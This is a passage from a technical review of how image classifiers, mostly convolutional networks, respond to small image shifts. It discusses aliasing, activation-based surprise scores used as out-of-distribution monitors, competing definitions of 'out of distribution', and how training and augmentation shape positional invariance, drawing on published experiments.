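Aliasing also complicates the results. Each of Marhaba's networks subsamples by a total factor of 2 or 4, and the thesis tabulates only odd shifts, so none of the shifts lines up with any network's pooling grid. Every result therefore combines the effects of misalignment, a new position and missing content.

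Shifts of 4 and 8 pixels would help separate these effects because they line up with the grid in all ten networks. If the share flagged at d = 4 were clearly below the shares at d = 3 and d = 5, misalignment would be a likely reason for the difference. If it lay on a smooth curve between them, the dense head's position-specific weights and the missing content would have to explain most of the rise. Alabau-Bosque and colleagues found regular peaks of this kind in accuracy, but their classifier used global average pooling, so its head had no position-specific weights that could hide the pattern.

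One way to test the effect of clipping is to place each garment on a larger black canvas, both in training and in the shifted images, so that no part of it leaves the frame when it moves. If the networks still flagged about half of the images at d = 3, clipping could not be the main cause.

### A network whose score stayed flat

Kozyra and Reinert (2026), in *TASTE*, also used a larger canvas, but with digits instead of clothing and a different score. Before training, they placed 28 by 28 pixel MNIST digits on a black 64 by 64 canvas, which adds 18 pixels on every side. For each test, they chose a maximum distance and moved every digit by a random offset within it. Accuracy and the score both stayed flat as the maximum distance grew. When they rotated the digits instead, accuracy fell and the score rose.

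Kozyra and Reinert's network differs from Marhaba's in ways that favour tolerance to shifts. It has five convolutional layers, uses average pooling instead of max pooling, and reduces each feature map to a single number before the dense layers, as global average pooling does. Kozyra and Reinert do not mention training on shifted digits, so the flat accuracy probably comes from the architecture and the wide margin. Many of the random offsets presumably did not line up with the pooling grid, so the flat accuracy also suggests that aliasing had little effect on the network's predictions.

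The flat score needs more care, because TASTE measures something other than unusual activations. Let f(x) be the probability that the network gives to its predicted class for image x, and let p be the distribution of the training images. The score for one image is

r(x) = Δf(x) + ∇log p(x) · ∇f(x).

Here ∇f is the gradient of f with respect to the pixels. The gradient ∇log p points in the direction that would make the image more typical of the training data, and a separate network estimates it. Δf is the sum of the second derivatives of f with respect to the pixels. Under mild conditions, the average of r over the training distribution is zero. For new images from a distribution q, it is

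S = −E[∇f(x) · ∇log(q(x)/p(x))],

where E is the average over q. S therefore registers a change in the images only to the extent that the change points in directions that affect the network's output.

Kozyra and Reinert illustrate this with the task of computing x₂ − x₁ from two numbers, x₁ and x₂, drawn from a standard normal distribution. If f does this perfectly, r(x) equals x₁ − x₂. Adding the same amount to both numbers leaves the answer and the average of r unchanged. Moving the inputs 10 units perpendicular to this, so that x₁ rises and x₂ falls, changes the average of r from 0 to about 14.1. A 10-unit shift in either direction lowers the average log probability of the inputs under p by 50, so a score based only on that probability cannot distinguish the two cases.

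If a network's output hardly depends on position, TASTE should stay close to zero when the image is shifted. CPL could still rise, because the activations may change or the shifted images may be atypical of the training data.

Averaging may also hide changes in individual images. In the MNIST test, Kozyra and Reinert average the signed values of r over the whole test set. If r rose by 5 for half the digits and fell by 5 for the other half, the mean would not change. Marhaba's figures are counts of individual images above a threshold, so opposite changes cannot cancel in the same way.

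| | Marhaba | Kozyra and Reinert |
|---|---|---|
| Images | clothing that fills the longer side of the frame | digits with a wide black margin |
| Pooling between layers | max pooling | average pooling |
| Head | flatten-and-dense | pooling to one value per map, then dense layers |
| Shifts | the same odd number of pixels along both axes | random offsets up to a maximum distance |
| Score | CPL for each image | mean of r over the test set |
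| Result | accuracy falls, share flagged rises | both stay flat |

The two experiments differ in too many ways to show which difference matters most, but they do show that a convolutional classifier does not always lose much accuracy when the image shifts. In Kozyra and Reinert's network, the dense layers should receive almost the same numbers wherever the digit is, so CPL would probably stay low too. Checking this prediction would not require retraining, because CPL uses only the activations of the existing network.

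### A larger network and photographs

Kozyra and Reinert also tested a larger network, a ResNet-18 trained first on ImageNet and then on CIFAR-10. One of their test sets, CIFAR-10-P, contains photographs altered by small shifts, rotations, scaling, shearing and motion blur. They compared ten detection scores by the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

The ten scores averaged only 0.52 to 0.61 across all these alterations. TASTE reached 0.60, and Mahalanobis distance, the most similar of the ten to CPL, reached 0.56. On photographs from unrelated collections, such as street numbers and textures, Mahalanobis distance reached 0.82. The network's activations therefore gave a much weaker signal for the small alterations than for entirely different pictures.

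Marhaba's figures allow a rough comparison on the same scale. For each of three thresholds, the thesis gives the share of shifted images and the share of test images that the networks flagged. Joining these points with straight lines gives an area under the curve of about 0.55 for a one-pixel shift and 0.85 for a three-pixel shift. The CIFAR-10-P result is closer to the one-pixel value.

The average over CIFAR-10-P combines shifts with other alterations, and a strong response to one could offset a weak response to another, so it cannot be used to determine how a surprise score grows with shift distance in the larger network. The evidence for a steep rise between one and three pixels still comes only from small networks with flatten-and-dense heads, on pictures of clothing.

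## What "out of distribution" means for a shifted image

Calling a shifted image out of distribution because of its surprise score involves an inference:

1. The image's activations are rare among the training images of its class.
2. An image with such rare activations is out of distribution.
3. The shifted image is therefore out of distribution.

Marhaba defines "out of distribution" to mean only that an image's activations are rare enough for its score to exceed the threshold. Calling an image out of distribution therefore adds nothing to the measurement. It would add something only if the phrase had a wider meaning, for example that the image shows something other than the ten kinds of clothing.

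After a three-pixel shift, 57.1% of the images have activations that are rare among the training images: they score above a threshold that only 1.4% of the unshifted training images exceed. CPL treats the units as independent, but the comparison still holds because the same formula applies to both groups. The other 42.9% of shifted images score no higher than the threshold, and rare activations alone do not show that an image came from a different source. The threshold also flags 4.3% of ordinary test images. If 10 images in 1,000 are shifted by three pixels and the rest resemble the test images, a monitor will flag about 6 shifted images and 43 ordinary ones.

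### Three meanings of the phrase

"Out of distribution" can mean that an image is unlikely under the distribution of training images, that its activations at one layer are unlikely for its class, or that it belongs to none of the known classes.

Fashion-MNIST garments fill the frame along their longer side, so a training image may have empty rows or empty columns at its edges, but hardly ever both. Shifting a shirt three pixels right and three down, and filling the gap with blank pixels, leaves three empty rows at the top and three empty columns on the left. The result is a very unlikely input, although it is still easily recognizable as a shirt.

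When an image has hundreds of pixels, its probability density can be a misleading measure of how unlikely it is. Suppose 784 pixel values vary independently, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The all-zero image has the highest density, yet a typical image lies about √784 = 28 units away from it, and images close to it practically never occur. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a large comparison of detectors, uses a definition based on regions instead. One distribution is out of distribution relative to a second if some region contains almost all of the first distribution's probability and practically none of the second's.

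Zhang and colleagues define "out of distribution" for pairs of an image and its label. Taken literally, their formal definition makes shirts with empty strips on two sides out of distribution, because the training data practically never contain such a pair. Yet they count a blurry photograph of a dog as in-distribution if "dog" is a known class. By that usage, the shifted shirt would be in-distribution too, because "shirt" is a known class.

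Whether activations are unlikely also depends on the network and the layer. If only 1% of training shirts produce activations in some range, the images that produce them are rare among training shirts, but a rare image can also produce common activations. For example, in a network without subsampling, with convolutions that wrap around the edges and global average pooling at the end, a cyclic shift leaves the averages unchanged. A shirt cut in two by the frame would get the same surprise score from these averages as the original, even if no such picture occurred in training.

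Whether an image belongs to a known class depends on what it shows, but class boundaries are not always clear. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, give the example of a classifier trained on dogs and vehicles. A cat belongs to a new class if the classes are "dog" and "vehicle", but it is an unfamiliar member of a known class if the network has in effect learned to separate animals from vehicles. They also mention violas, which people can hardly tell from violins in photographs. If "violin" is a known class and "viola" is not, a viola belongs to a new class but may look ordinary and produce ordinary activations.

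| Image | Unlikely as an input | Unlikely activations for the class | None of the known classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing shifted three pixels, Marhaba's networks | yes | in 57% of cases | no |
| Clothing shifted cyclically, fully invariant network | yes | no more than before the shift | no |
| Random pixels, clothing classifier | yes | usually | yes |
| Viola, classifier that includes violins | probably not | probably not | yes |

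### A change of appearance and a change of class

A covariate shift is a change in how the images look, and a semantic shift is the arrival of new classes. "Shift" here means a change in the data, not a movement of the picture. In the notation of Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, a covariate shift changes P(x), the distribution of images, but not P(y | x), the probability of label y given image x. In a semantic shift, the test data contain only classes that were absent from training.

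*Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats semantic shift and covariate shift as separate axes, and an image can change along either or both. Moving a shirt by three pixels is only a covariate shift. A bicycle given to a clothing classifier is a semantic shift because its class is new, and a bicycle photographed at night differs in both ways.

The distinction is less clear for large shifts. A 15-pixel shift leaves a 13-by-13 piece of the original, which could come from a shirt, a coat or a pullover. The experimenter knows the right label, but the picture may no longer contain enough information to determine it. The training data contain no such pictures, so they can't be used to estimate P(y | x) and check whether the condition holds. In practice, someone has to judge whether a person would still give the picture the same label.

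### Surprise is a poor guide to error

Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky describe a third definition, used in recent work on failure detection, in which an image is in-distribution if the model classifies it correctly and out of distribution if it doesn't. By that definition, 44.1% of the clothing images are still in-distribution after a three-pixel shift.

Marhaba's results show how well the surprise score matches this standard. The thesis gives the accuracy before any flagging and the share of images that are both unflagged and correctly classified. The other groups follow from these by subtraction. The table gives each group as a percentage of all shifted images, averaged over ten networks, at a threshold of three standard deviations.

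| Shift in pixels, each way | Flagged, correct | Flagged, wrong | Unflagged, correct | Unflagged, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.3 | 2.0 | 83.1 | 7.6 |
| 3 | 22.6 | 34.5 | 21.5 | 21.4 |
| 5 | 6.8 | 56.5 | 7.3 | 29.4 |
| 7 | 5.2 | 59.8 | 3.7 | 31.3 |

After a one-pixel shift, the classifier is right about most of the images the monitor flags, and the monitor misses most of the classifier's errors. After a three-pixel shift, the monitor flags 62% of the errors but also 51% of the correctly classified images. At this shift, the classifier is about as likely to be wrong as right on an unflagged image.

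For three-pixel shifts, a wrongly classified image has about a 0.57 chance of scoring higher than a correctly classified one, where 0.5 is guessing. This is a rough estimate from the thesis's three thresholds. The same calculation gave 0.85 for telling these shifted images from ordinary test images, so the score detects the shift much better than the errors that the shift causes. Even 0.57 may be too high for a monitor in use, since the thesis appears to compare images with their true class, which a monitor would not know.

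The results differ for adversarial images. On images made with DeepFool, an attack that searches for a small alteration that changes the label, the same networks flagged 53% of the errors and only 14% of the correct answers. Marhaba concludes that flagging can remove up to 70% to 90% of errors, often without a significant loss of correct answers, but this fits some of the attacks better than the shifts.

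The thesis's main measure of success does not show this difference, because it counts an outcome as harmless if the network classifies the image correctly or the monitor flags it. By this measure, 78.6% of outcomes are harmless for three-pixel shifts, but a monitor that flagged every image would score 100%.

Merlo and colleagues found many rotated images that the network misclassified even though their activations looked normal for the predicted class. They suggest that attackers could use such images to evade any defence based on this surprise score.

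### The case for flagging

Marhaba, Merlo and colleagues argue that a network's accuracy on ordinary images may not hold for an image that produces very different activations. The ten networks classified about 92% of their test images correctly, but that figure estimates their accuracy only for images collected and framed in the same way. It does not cover a shirt in a position that the data never contained. On training images shifted by three pixels, accuracy fell to 44.1%.

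On this view, it is not a mistake to flag an image that the network classifies correctly, because the person relying on the network does not know which answers are correct. They know only that the image belongs to a group for which the measured accuracy no longer applies. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* makes a similar case for detecting covariate shift, using the example of a system deployed at night. The objects may all be familiar, but one would still expect the system to perform worse.

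Having a person check a flagged image is worthwhile if the probability of an error times the cost of an undetected error is greater than the cost of the check. The classifier is wrong on 60% of the images flagged after a three-pixel shift, so checking them is worthwhile if an undetected error costs more than about 1.7 times as much as a check. After a one-pixel shift, it is wrong on 22% of flagged images, and the threshold rises to about 4.7 times.

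The same calculation shows a weakness of flagging images one by one. After a three-pixel shift, half of the unflagged images are misclassified too, so if an error is more than twice as bad as having to do a check, it is worth checking them all. The score is more useful for detecting a change in the whole stream of images, such as one caused by a camera that has slipped. The monitor would flag about one in 20 ordinary images, compared with about 11 in 20 images shifted by three pixels.

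### The case for accepting a changed appearance

Yang, Zhou and Liu (2022), in *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*, object that treating every change of appearance as a warning sign contradicts machine learning's main goal of generalising beyond the training data. They propose full-spectrum detection, in which a detector should accept known classes in a new appearance and reject only new classes.

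Zhang and colleagues add two reasons. The first is that a person sorting pictures of dogs and cars would not mark an oddly lit dog as unknown. The second is that a system that withholds its answer whenever the detector flags an image loses the benefit of a classifier that copes with the change. The clothing results illustrate this loss, because after a one-pixel shift the monitor flags almost four correct answers for every error it catches.

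Yang, Zhou and Liu trained a small network on MNIST digits to test detectors. In the classic test, the detector had to separate MNIST test digits from pictures of other things. In the full-spectrum test, it also had to accept digits from two other collections, USPS and SVHN. The table shows the area under the ROC curve, in percent, with Fashion-MNIST clothing as the new classes. Guessing gives 50.

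| Score | MNIST digits only | USPS and SVHN digits accepted too |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 99.4 | 39.7 |
| Mahalanobis distance | over 99 | 60.4 |
| SEM | 95.0 | 80.2 |

Softmax confidence scored below 50, which means that the detector usually scored clothing as more like an MNIST digit than the accepted digits were. The test is hard because 78% of the accepted images came from the two other collections, and most of those were photographs of house numbers.

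In the classic test, a score based only on image style separated clothing from digits almost perfectly, at 99.9. The score used the mean and standard deviation of each first-layer feature map, which carry little information about what a picture shows. A detector can therefore do very well on this test by responding to appearance alone, so a good result doesn't show that it recognises new classes.

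SEM is the score that Yang, Zhou and Liu designed to correct for this. It subtracts the style part from the overall likelihood of the image's features:

SEM(x) = log p(x) − log p(xₙ).

Here x stands for the features from the last layers and xₙ for the style statistics from the first layers. Suppose an ordinary image has log p(x) = −20 and log p(xₙ) = −5, so its score, the difference between them, is −15. If a change of lighting lowers both terms by 15, the score stays at −15 and the detector still accepts the image.

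The effect of shifting the image would probably not cancel in this way. If the object stays in view and the first layer does not subsample, the mean and standard deviation of each first-layer map hardly change, but in a network with a flatten-and-dense head, the later features can change a lot. If, for example, log p(x) = −35 and log p(xₙ) = −5, SEM falls to −30, as it might for a new class. Full-spectrum detection would require accepting the shifted shirt, but correcting for style does not achieve this.

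### How detectors respond to harmless changes

The same problem appears with photographs. Zhang and colleagues tested detectors on ImageNet, first with ordinary photographs of the known classes, then with corrupted pictures, pictures in other styles and a newly collected test set added to them. When the new classes closely resembled the known ones, adding these images lowered most detectors' area under the ROC curve by more than 10 points. Detection with softmax confidence fell from 76.0 to 60.8. MOS, which sorts the classes into broader groups, had the smallest drop, from 72.9 to 66.2.

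Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky tried to separate the two kinds of change more cleanly. They selected 31,807 images from 637 classes outside ImageNet's standard 1,000, using classes with little ambiguity and images collected in the same way as the originals. They compared these with pictures of known classes in unusual styles, matching groups from the two sets by their visual distance to the closest standard ImageNet image. At similar distances, modern detectors responded more strongly to the changed styles than to the new classes. Detectors also responded strongly to changes of appearance when the network was untrained, with random weights, so part of the response doesn't depend on what the network has learned about classes.

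In one example, zooming in on a photograph of an ostrich, which is an affine transformation, left the network's prediction unchanged. But the photograph's rank among the new-class images dropped by 38.4% with one detector, ViM, and by 39.6% with another, ReAct. This is a single photograph, but it shows that a change of geometry can make a correctly classified image look much more like a new class.

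A score that takes the classifier's task into account may respond less to harmless changes. Kozyra and Reinert report that in their 2026 experiments, one such score, TASTE, closely followed the drop in the classifier's performance. As a detector, it was competitive with established methods, but its advantage depended on the kind of change.

### When a monitor should flag a shifted shirt

In full-spectrum detection, a detector should accept changed images of known classes, but this is safe only if the classifier can still label them correctly. In the ImageNet comparison by Zhang and colleagues, accuracy on known classes was 76.2% for ordinary photographs and 54.4% when changed images were included. A detector that accepted all of these images would be correct by the benchmark's standard but would let many wrong labels through.

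The case for flagging three-pixel shifts is stronger for Marhaba's networks, which get more than half of the shifted images wrong even though the images still show shirts and coats. For a network whose accuracy stays flat as the object moves, like the one Kozyra and Reinert trained on digits with a wide margin, flagging shifted images would only withhold good answers. The decision to flag should depend on measured accuracy on shifted images. A surprise score cannot replace that measurement, because it can be high when the answer is right and low when it is wrong.

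TASTE uses a related criterion, responding only to changes that affect the model's output. This criterion suits the shifted shirt better than a test of whether the image is unusual, though a change can affect the output without making the answer wrong.

Whether a shifted shirt should be flagged also depends on what the flag is for. If flagged images go to people looking for new kinds of clothing, shifted shirts waste their time. If the flag protects a decision that depends on the label, shifted shirts are worth flagging when the network often misclassifies them. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) argues for distinguishing kinds of change even within the covariate type, because their risks and remedies differ. A noisy image may need denoising, while a shifted shirt may only need recentring, provided that none of it has left the frame. A single score above a threshold does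 not indicate which remedy applies.

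## What training teaches a network about position

Most classifiers subsample or end in a dense head, so their structure does not guarantee invariance to shifts. They can still learn some invariance from the data, especially if augmentation places each image at many positions.

### Full and partial invariance

Azulay and Weiss distinguish between full and partial invariance. A fully invariant classifier gives the same output for any pattern and its shifted copy. Their example is a classifier that uses only the image's power spectrum, which records how strongly stripes of each width and direction occur but not where they are. A partially invariant classifier gives the same output only if the pattern, or one like it, appeared in training. Learned invariance may be only partial, whereas geometric invariance holds for any image.

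The reason lies in the loss, the number that training tries to minimise. If training shifts the images at random, the loss is

L = (1/N) Σ E[ℓ(f(Txₙ), yₙ)],

where xₙ is one of the N training images, yₙ is its label, ℓ is the penalty for a wrong output, and E is the average over the random shifts T. Every term contains a training image and a shift from the chosen range. A network can therefore bring the loss close to zero without being invariant for other images or for larger shifts.

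Suppose a dense unit receives one feature map that responds to collars and another that responds to buckles. In the training images, collars occur everywhere but buckles only in the middle. If the collar weights differ across positions, the output depends on where the collar is, which tends to raise the loss, so training evens them out. The buckle weights near the border multiply only zeros, so their values do not affect the loss. The unit therefore becomes invariant to the position of collars but not of buckles.

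Azulay and Weiss point out that a network could also learn filters that respond mainly to coarse patterns. Its feature maps would then be shiftable for every image, but minimizing the loss does not require such filters.

The loss also depends on the penultimate activations only through the class scores, so a network that has learned to keep the same label when an image shifts can still produce a high surprise score for the shifted image.

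### One-pixel shifts of ImageNet photographs

Azulay and Weiss tested how much invariance six trained networks had learned, three from Keras and three from PyTorch, using 1,000 random ImageNet photographs. In one test, they moved a crop window by one pixel. In two others, they shrank the photograph, placed it on a black or filled-in background, and moved it by one pixel. In the fourth, they kept the shrunken photograph in place on the black background and enlarged it by one pixel, for example from 100 to 101 pixels.

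People cannot see the difference between the two versions. Unlike an attacker, Azulay and Weiss did not search for changes that would fool the network. The table shows how often the predicted label changed for two of the four tests.

| Network | Crop shift | Shift on a black field |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16, Keras | 5% | 11% |
| VGG16, PyTorch | 6% | 18% |
| ResNet50, Keras | 14% | 29% |
| ResNet50, PyTorch | 6% | 20% |
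| DenseNet121, PyTorch | 7% | 19% |

In every row, the rate on the black field is at least twice the rate for crops. The two versions of ResNet50 also differ widely, so training or implementation details matter as well as the overall design.

These networks are usually trained on random crops, but not on small photographs against black backgrounds. To test whether this explains the gap, Azulay and Weiss varied the size of the embedded photograph. At about 220 pixels, close to the input size of VGG16 and ResNet50, a one-pixel change altered the label about 10% of the time. At about 100 pixels, the rate was about 30% for the more modern networks. The unfamiliar size is a plausible cause, but some of the increase may occur because one pixel is a larger fraction of a smaller picture.

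### Photographer's bias and typical images

Random crops vary an object's position less than one might expect, because the original photographs are framed so similarly. Azulay and Weiss marked the dogs' eyes by hand in ImageNet's pictures of Tibetan terriers. Almost all the pictures were centred close-ups of the face, so the eyes clustered in one area and the distance between them varied little. Tests on ImageNet's other classes also showed strong bias in position and size. Because of this photographer's bias, a network can classify the training images well even if it works only for a narrow range of positions and sizes.

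If a network learns invariance only for images like those it was trained on, it should be more sensitive to shifts in unusual photographs. Azulay and Weiss measured how typical a photograph is by comparing its penultimate-layer activations in ResNet50 with those of every training image, then averaging its correlation with the ten closest matches. A close-up of a dog's face scores high, while a distant dog among other objects scores low.

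They then shifted the crop window by one pixel. The label almost never changed for the most typical photographs, but changed nearly 30% of the time for the least typical. The black field cannot explain this result, because all the pictures were ordinary crops like those used in training. The three networks they tested had similar curves, even though the typicality measure came from only one of them.

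Unusual photographs are probably also harder to classify, so their top two classes may be almost tied. Near-ties cannot explain the whole effect, however, because the average change in the top class's probability was also larger for less typical photographs.

Typicality is close to a nearest-neighbour surprise score with the sign reversed, except that it uses the training images of all classes. The result therefore means that a shift is more likely to change an image's predicted label if the image's activations were already unusual.

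Marhaba's networks are a more extreme case, because their training images probably showed each garment in only one position. The loss therefore probably did little to make the networks robust to a three-pixel shift.

### What augmentation adds

More varied augmentation should widen the range of images for which a network is invariant. Azulay and Weiss tested this by training versions of ResNet50 on CIFAR-10, one without augmentation, one with images randomly shrunk and shifted on a black field, and one with images randomly enlarged and cropped. They measured one-pixel sensitivity at different image sizes. Augmentation helped mainly within the range of changes it covered, and they saw no sign that the networks had learned invariance to shifts in general.

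Even the way the border is filled can affect accuracy. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) filled the gaps left by shifts and rotations with either black or a mirror image of the nearby content. Networks trained with one kind of fill lost significant accuracy on the other.

A network's predicted labels can still be unstable under shifts within the range it was trained on. In *Feature-level augmentation to improve robustness of deep neural networks to affine transformations*, Sandru, Georgescu and Ionescu (2022) trained two convolutional networks with random shifts of up to 15 pixels, as well as rotations and changes of scale. They then shifted test images by up to 20 pixels in one-pixel steps and counted how often the predicted label changed between steps.

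| Images | ResNet-18 | DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|
| Tiny ImageNet, 200 classes of small photographs | 12.9% | 9.1% |
| Caltech-256, 256 classes of objects | 5.8% | 4.0% |
| Food-101, 101 kinds of food | 6.4% | 4.1% |

About a quarter of the steps lie beyond the 15 pixels used in training. If the label changed only at these steps, it would have to change at more than half of them to produce the 12.9% in the table, so some of the changes very probably occurred within the trained range.

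These results are compatible with Kauderer-Abrams's finding that augmentation greatly reduced sensitivity to position, because some labels can still change even when average sensitivity falls sharply.

### Invariance that carries over to new objects

Other experiments suggest that networks can learn more than a separate tolerance for each familiar object. *Convolutional Neural Networks Are Not Invariant to Translation* (Biscione and Bowers, 2021) tested whether a network that learns an object at one position can recognise it elsewhere. The network was trained on 50 × 50 pixel pictures at the left edge of a black 224 × 224 canvas, then tested on the same pictures all over the canvas. Because the test reused the training pictures, errors came from the change of position and not from unfamiliar examples.

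With random starting weights, most networks failed this test. AlexNet and VGG16 did no better than guessing. DenseNet-121, in which every layer has access to the outputs of earlier layers, was the only one with consistently high accuracy on most of the five datasets. ResNet-50 did poorly despite its global average pooling, and its accuracy formed a checkerboard pattern across the canvas, which suggests aliasing. VGG16 reached 98% accuracy when Biscione and Bowers gave it global average pooling.

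Training on ImageNet before the test improved every network. On handwritten letters, VGG16's accuracy across the canvas rose from 5%, close to the 3.8% expected from guessing, to 84%, even though ImageNet is not a dataset of letters.

Biscione and Bowers suspected that the random crops in ImageNet training had taught the networks to tolerate shifts. To test this, they trained networks on simpler images placed all over the canvas, then on new objects placed at the left edge. After training on letters at every position and then digits at one position, VGG16 recognised the digits across the whole canvas with 96.8% accuracy. Its tolerance for shifts had carried over from the letters to the digits.

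Further tests with VGG16 show how much this depends on where the letters appear.

| Positions of the letters in training | Result |
|---|---|
| Every letter anywhere | digits learned at one position recognised almost everywhere |
| 18 letters, two in each of nine areas | letters recognised only in their own areas, and no carry-over to digits |
| Every letter anywhere except the upper right quarter | partial recognition in the upper right |
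| A to S outside the upper right, T to Z inside it | A to S not recognised in the upper right |
| A to Y anywhere, Z only in the upper right | Z not recognised elsewhere |

Covering the whole canvas during training is therefore not enough to make a network tolerant to shifts. When each class has its own area, position helps to identify the class, and a network can lower its loss by using it. In the last row, 25 letters moved freely, but the network still did not extend its tolerance to Z. Z appeared only in the upper right during training, so any other position was evidence against Z. By contrast, when the network learned all ten digits at one position, position did not help to distinguish them.

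Further training can also weaken learned invariance. Networks trained on rendered objects placed all over the canvas reached at least 95% accuracy. After more training on the same objects at the left edge only, their accuracy over the whole canvas fell to about 80%. Biscione and Bowers attribute this to catastrophic interference, in which new training overwrites weights that the network needs for what it learned earlier.

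To measure invariance before this further training, they compared penultimate activations directly. Let T be the average cosine similarity between an object at the left edge and the same object elsewhere, and U the average similarity between different objects at those positions. Their measure is

I = (T − U) / (1 − U).

The measure equals 1 if moving an object does not change the direction of its activation vector, and 0 if moving it changes the activations as much as replacing it with another object. For example, T = 0.9 and U = 0.4 give 0.83. In untrained networks, the measure was almost always below 0.2. After training on one collection of pictures placed all over the canvas, it averaged 0.83 for other collections.

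This seems to contradict Azulay and Weiss, who found little invariance outside the training conditions, but the set-ups differ. Biscione and Bowers changed the objects but kept their size, the black background and the range of positions the same as in the earlier training, whereas Azulay and Weiss changed the size and the surroundings. Learned invariance may therefore carry over to new shapes more easily than to new viewing conditions.

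The tests also used different measures of success. Biscione and Bowers measured average accuracy over large shifts, and most of their datasets had only ten classes. Azulay and Weiss counted every time a one-pixel shift changed the predicted label, using 1,000 classes, many of them similar. A network can have high average accuracy and still change its answer at particular positions.

Fashion-MNIST was one of the five datasets Biscione and Bowers used. Their results suggest that training Marhaba's networks on garments at many positions would make their penultimate-layer activations more stable, and probably lower the surprise scores of shifted images. However, they did not compute these scores, and the activations of individual units can still move into rare histogram bins when the cosine similarity is close to 1.

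### Random shifts and worst-case shifts

Shifman and Weiss distinguish two measures of stability under shifts, a difference that a single rate of change can hide. Consistency is the probability that a random shift from an allowed set leaves the output unchanged. Adversarial robustness is the share of images whose output stays the same under every shift in the set. If four out of ten images each change label under two of eight possible shifts, consistency is 72/80, or 90%, but robustness is 60%.

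Engstrom and colleagues measured a similar gap in accuracy. They allowed shifts of up to 3 pixels along each axis for MNIST and CIFAR-10, and up to 24 for ImageNet. To measure worst-case accuracy, they tried a five-by-five grid of shifts and counted an image as correct only if the network classified it correctly at every one.

| Images | Augmentation in training | Unshifted accuracy | Random shift | Worst shift |
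|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | standard | 99.3% | 98.6% | 89.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | no random crops | 90.3% | 82.0% | 46.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | random crops | 92.6% | 88.5% | 66.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | random shifts and rotations | 90.0% | 91.8% | 79.0% |
| ImageNet | no random crops | 70.8% | 66.8% | 45.2% |
| ImageNet | random crops | 76.0% | 73.2% | 60.4% |
| ImageNet | random shifts and rotations | 66.0% | 70.3% | 45.7% |

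On CIFAR-10, augmentation clearly improved worst-case accuracy. On ImageNet, random crops helped, but training with random shifts and rotations gave almost the same worst-case accuracy as training without random crops. With shifts and rotations in training, both networks were more accurate on randomly shifted images than on unshifted ones. This fits partial invariance, since the networks had adapted to the altered images and unaltered ones had become less typical.

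Engstrom and colleagues also checked whether clipping caused the losses. They trained new networks on images placed on a larger black canvas, so that shifts pushed no content out of the frame. For CIFAR-10 without random crops, the worst shift still reduced accuracy from 89.7% to 47.9%, so clipping cannot explain the failures. Training with random crops made a large difference, and accuracy fell only from 91.8% to 83.4%. On ImageNet, however, accuracy fell from 73.6% to 28.0% even with random crops.

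Finding the worst case requires trying many positions. For shifts combined with rotations of up to 30 degrees, following the gradient of the loss reduced the standard ImageNet network's accuracy to 63.1%. Picking the worst of ten random changes reduced it to 47.8%, and searching a full grid of changes reduced it to 31.4%. The loss has many peaks as the image moves, so following the gradient often leads to a minor one. *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019) confirms that grid search works best, and reports that a finer grid of 7,500 changes lowered accuracy only slightly further.

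### Whether scale changes the picture

Some researchers expected that very large training sets would make networks robust without special architectures. Shifman and Weiss tested this with open-CLIP, trained on two billion captioned images, and DINOv2, trained on a large collection of unlabeled images. They compared them with networks trained in the usual way on ImageNet, including ConvNeXt-L, a large modern convolutional network.

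Other programs often use the activations of models like these, so Shifman and Weiss tested the activations as well as the label. For each of 1,000 photographs, they searched 1,300 images of the same class for the one with the most similar activations. They then moved the crop window by one pixel and repeated the search. If it returned a different image, they counted the activations as changed. The table shows how often each output changed.

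| Model | Nearest image, random shift | Nearest image, worst shift | Label, random shift | Label, worst shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 24.0% | 53.7% | 5.5% | 13.6% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 13.7% | 34.4% | 2.1% | 5.7% |
| open-CLIP | 18.0% | 43.0% | 5.6% | 14.6% |
| DINOv2 | 15.2% | 37.6% | 2.4% | 6.6% |

Shifman and Weiss report that the worst one-pixel shift can significantly change the representation of about 40% of test images in leading models. A random one-pixel shift changed which image was nearest for 15% to 18% of photographs in DINOv2 and open-CLIP, and labels changed far less often.

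The retrieval test is also strict. Two of the 1,300 pictures in the same class may be almost equally similar to the photograph, and then a tiny change in the activations can reverse their order. A different nearest image therefore does not necessarily mean that the activations moved far or that a surprise score would rise.

The comparison gives little evidence that scale alone solves the problem. DINOv2 was more stable than ResNet50, but ConvNeXt-L, which had a smaller training set than DINOv2, was slightly more stable still. Open-CLIP's labels changed about as often as ResNet50's, but these rates are not strictly comparable because Shifman and Weiss assigned Open-CLIP's labels by comparing neighbouring images instead of fitting a linear classifier.

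Larger shifts changed the label more often. The worst shift of up to nine pixels changed DINOv2's label for 15.8% of the photographs. In some examples, the probability of the correct class rose and fell at regular intervals as the window moved. Shifman and Weiss attribute this to the patch grid, which remains part of a vision transformer no matter how many images it trains on.

### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

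In *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025) tested models that answer questions about images. They shifted each image cyclically to the left or right by up to 16 pixels, in steps of four, and checked whether the answer changed. The questions came from NaturalBench, a collection of simple-looking questions that models often get wrong.

| Model | Images with at least one changed answer | Average share of shifts that changed the answer |
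|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 19% | 8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 17% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 17% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 24% | 8% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 11% | 4% |

The two commercial models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, were no more stable than the much smaller open ones, although Rosenfeld and colleagues tested them on only the first 560 images. Commercial models can give different answers to identical inputs, so the shift may not have caused every change. Across the models, stable answers were more likely to be correct, which is similar to the link between typical images and stable labels.

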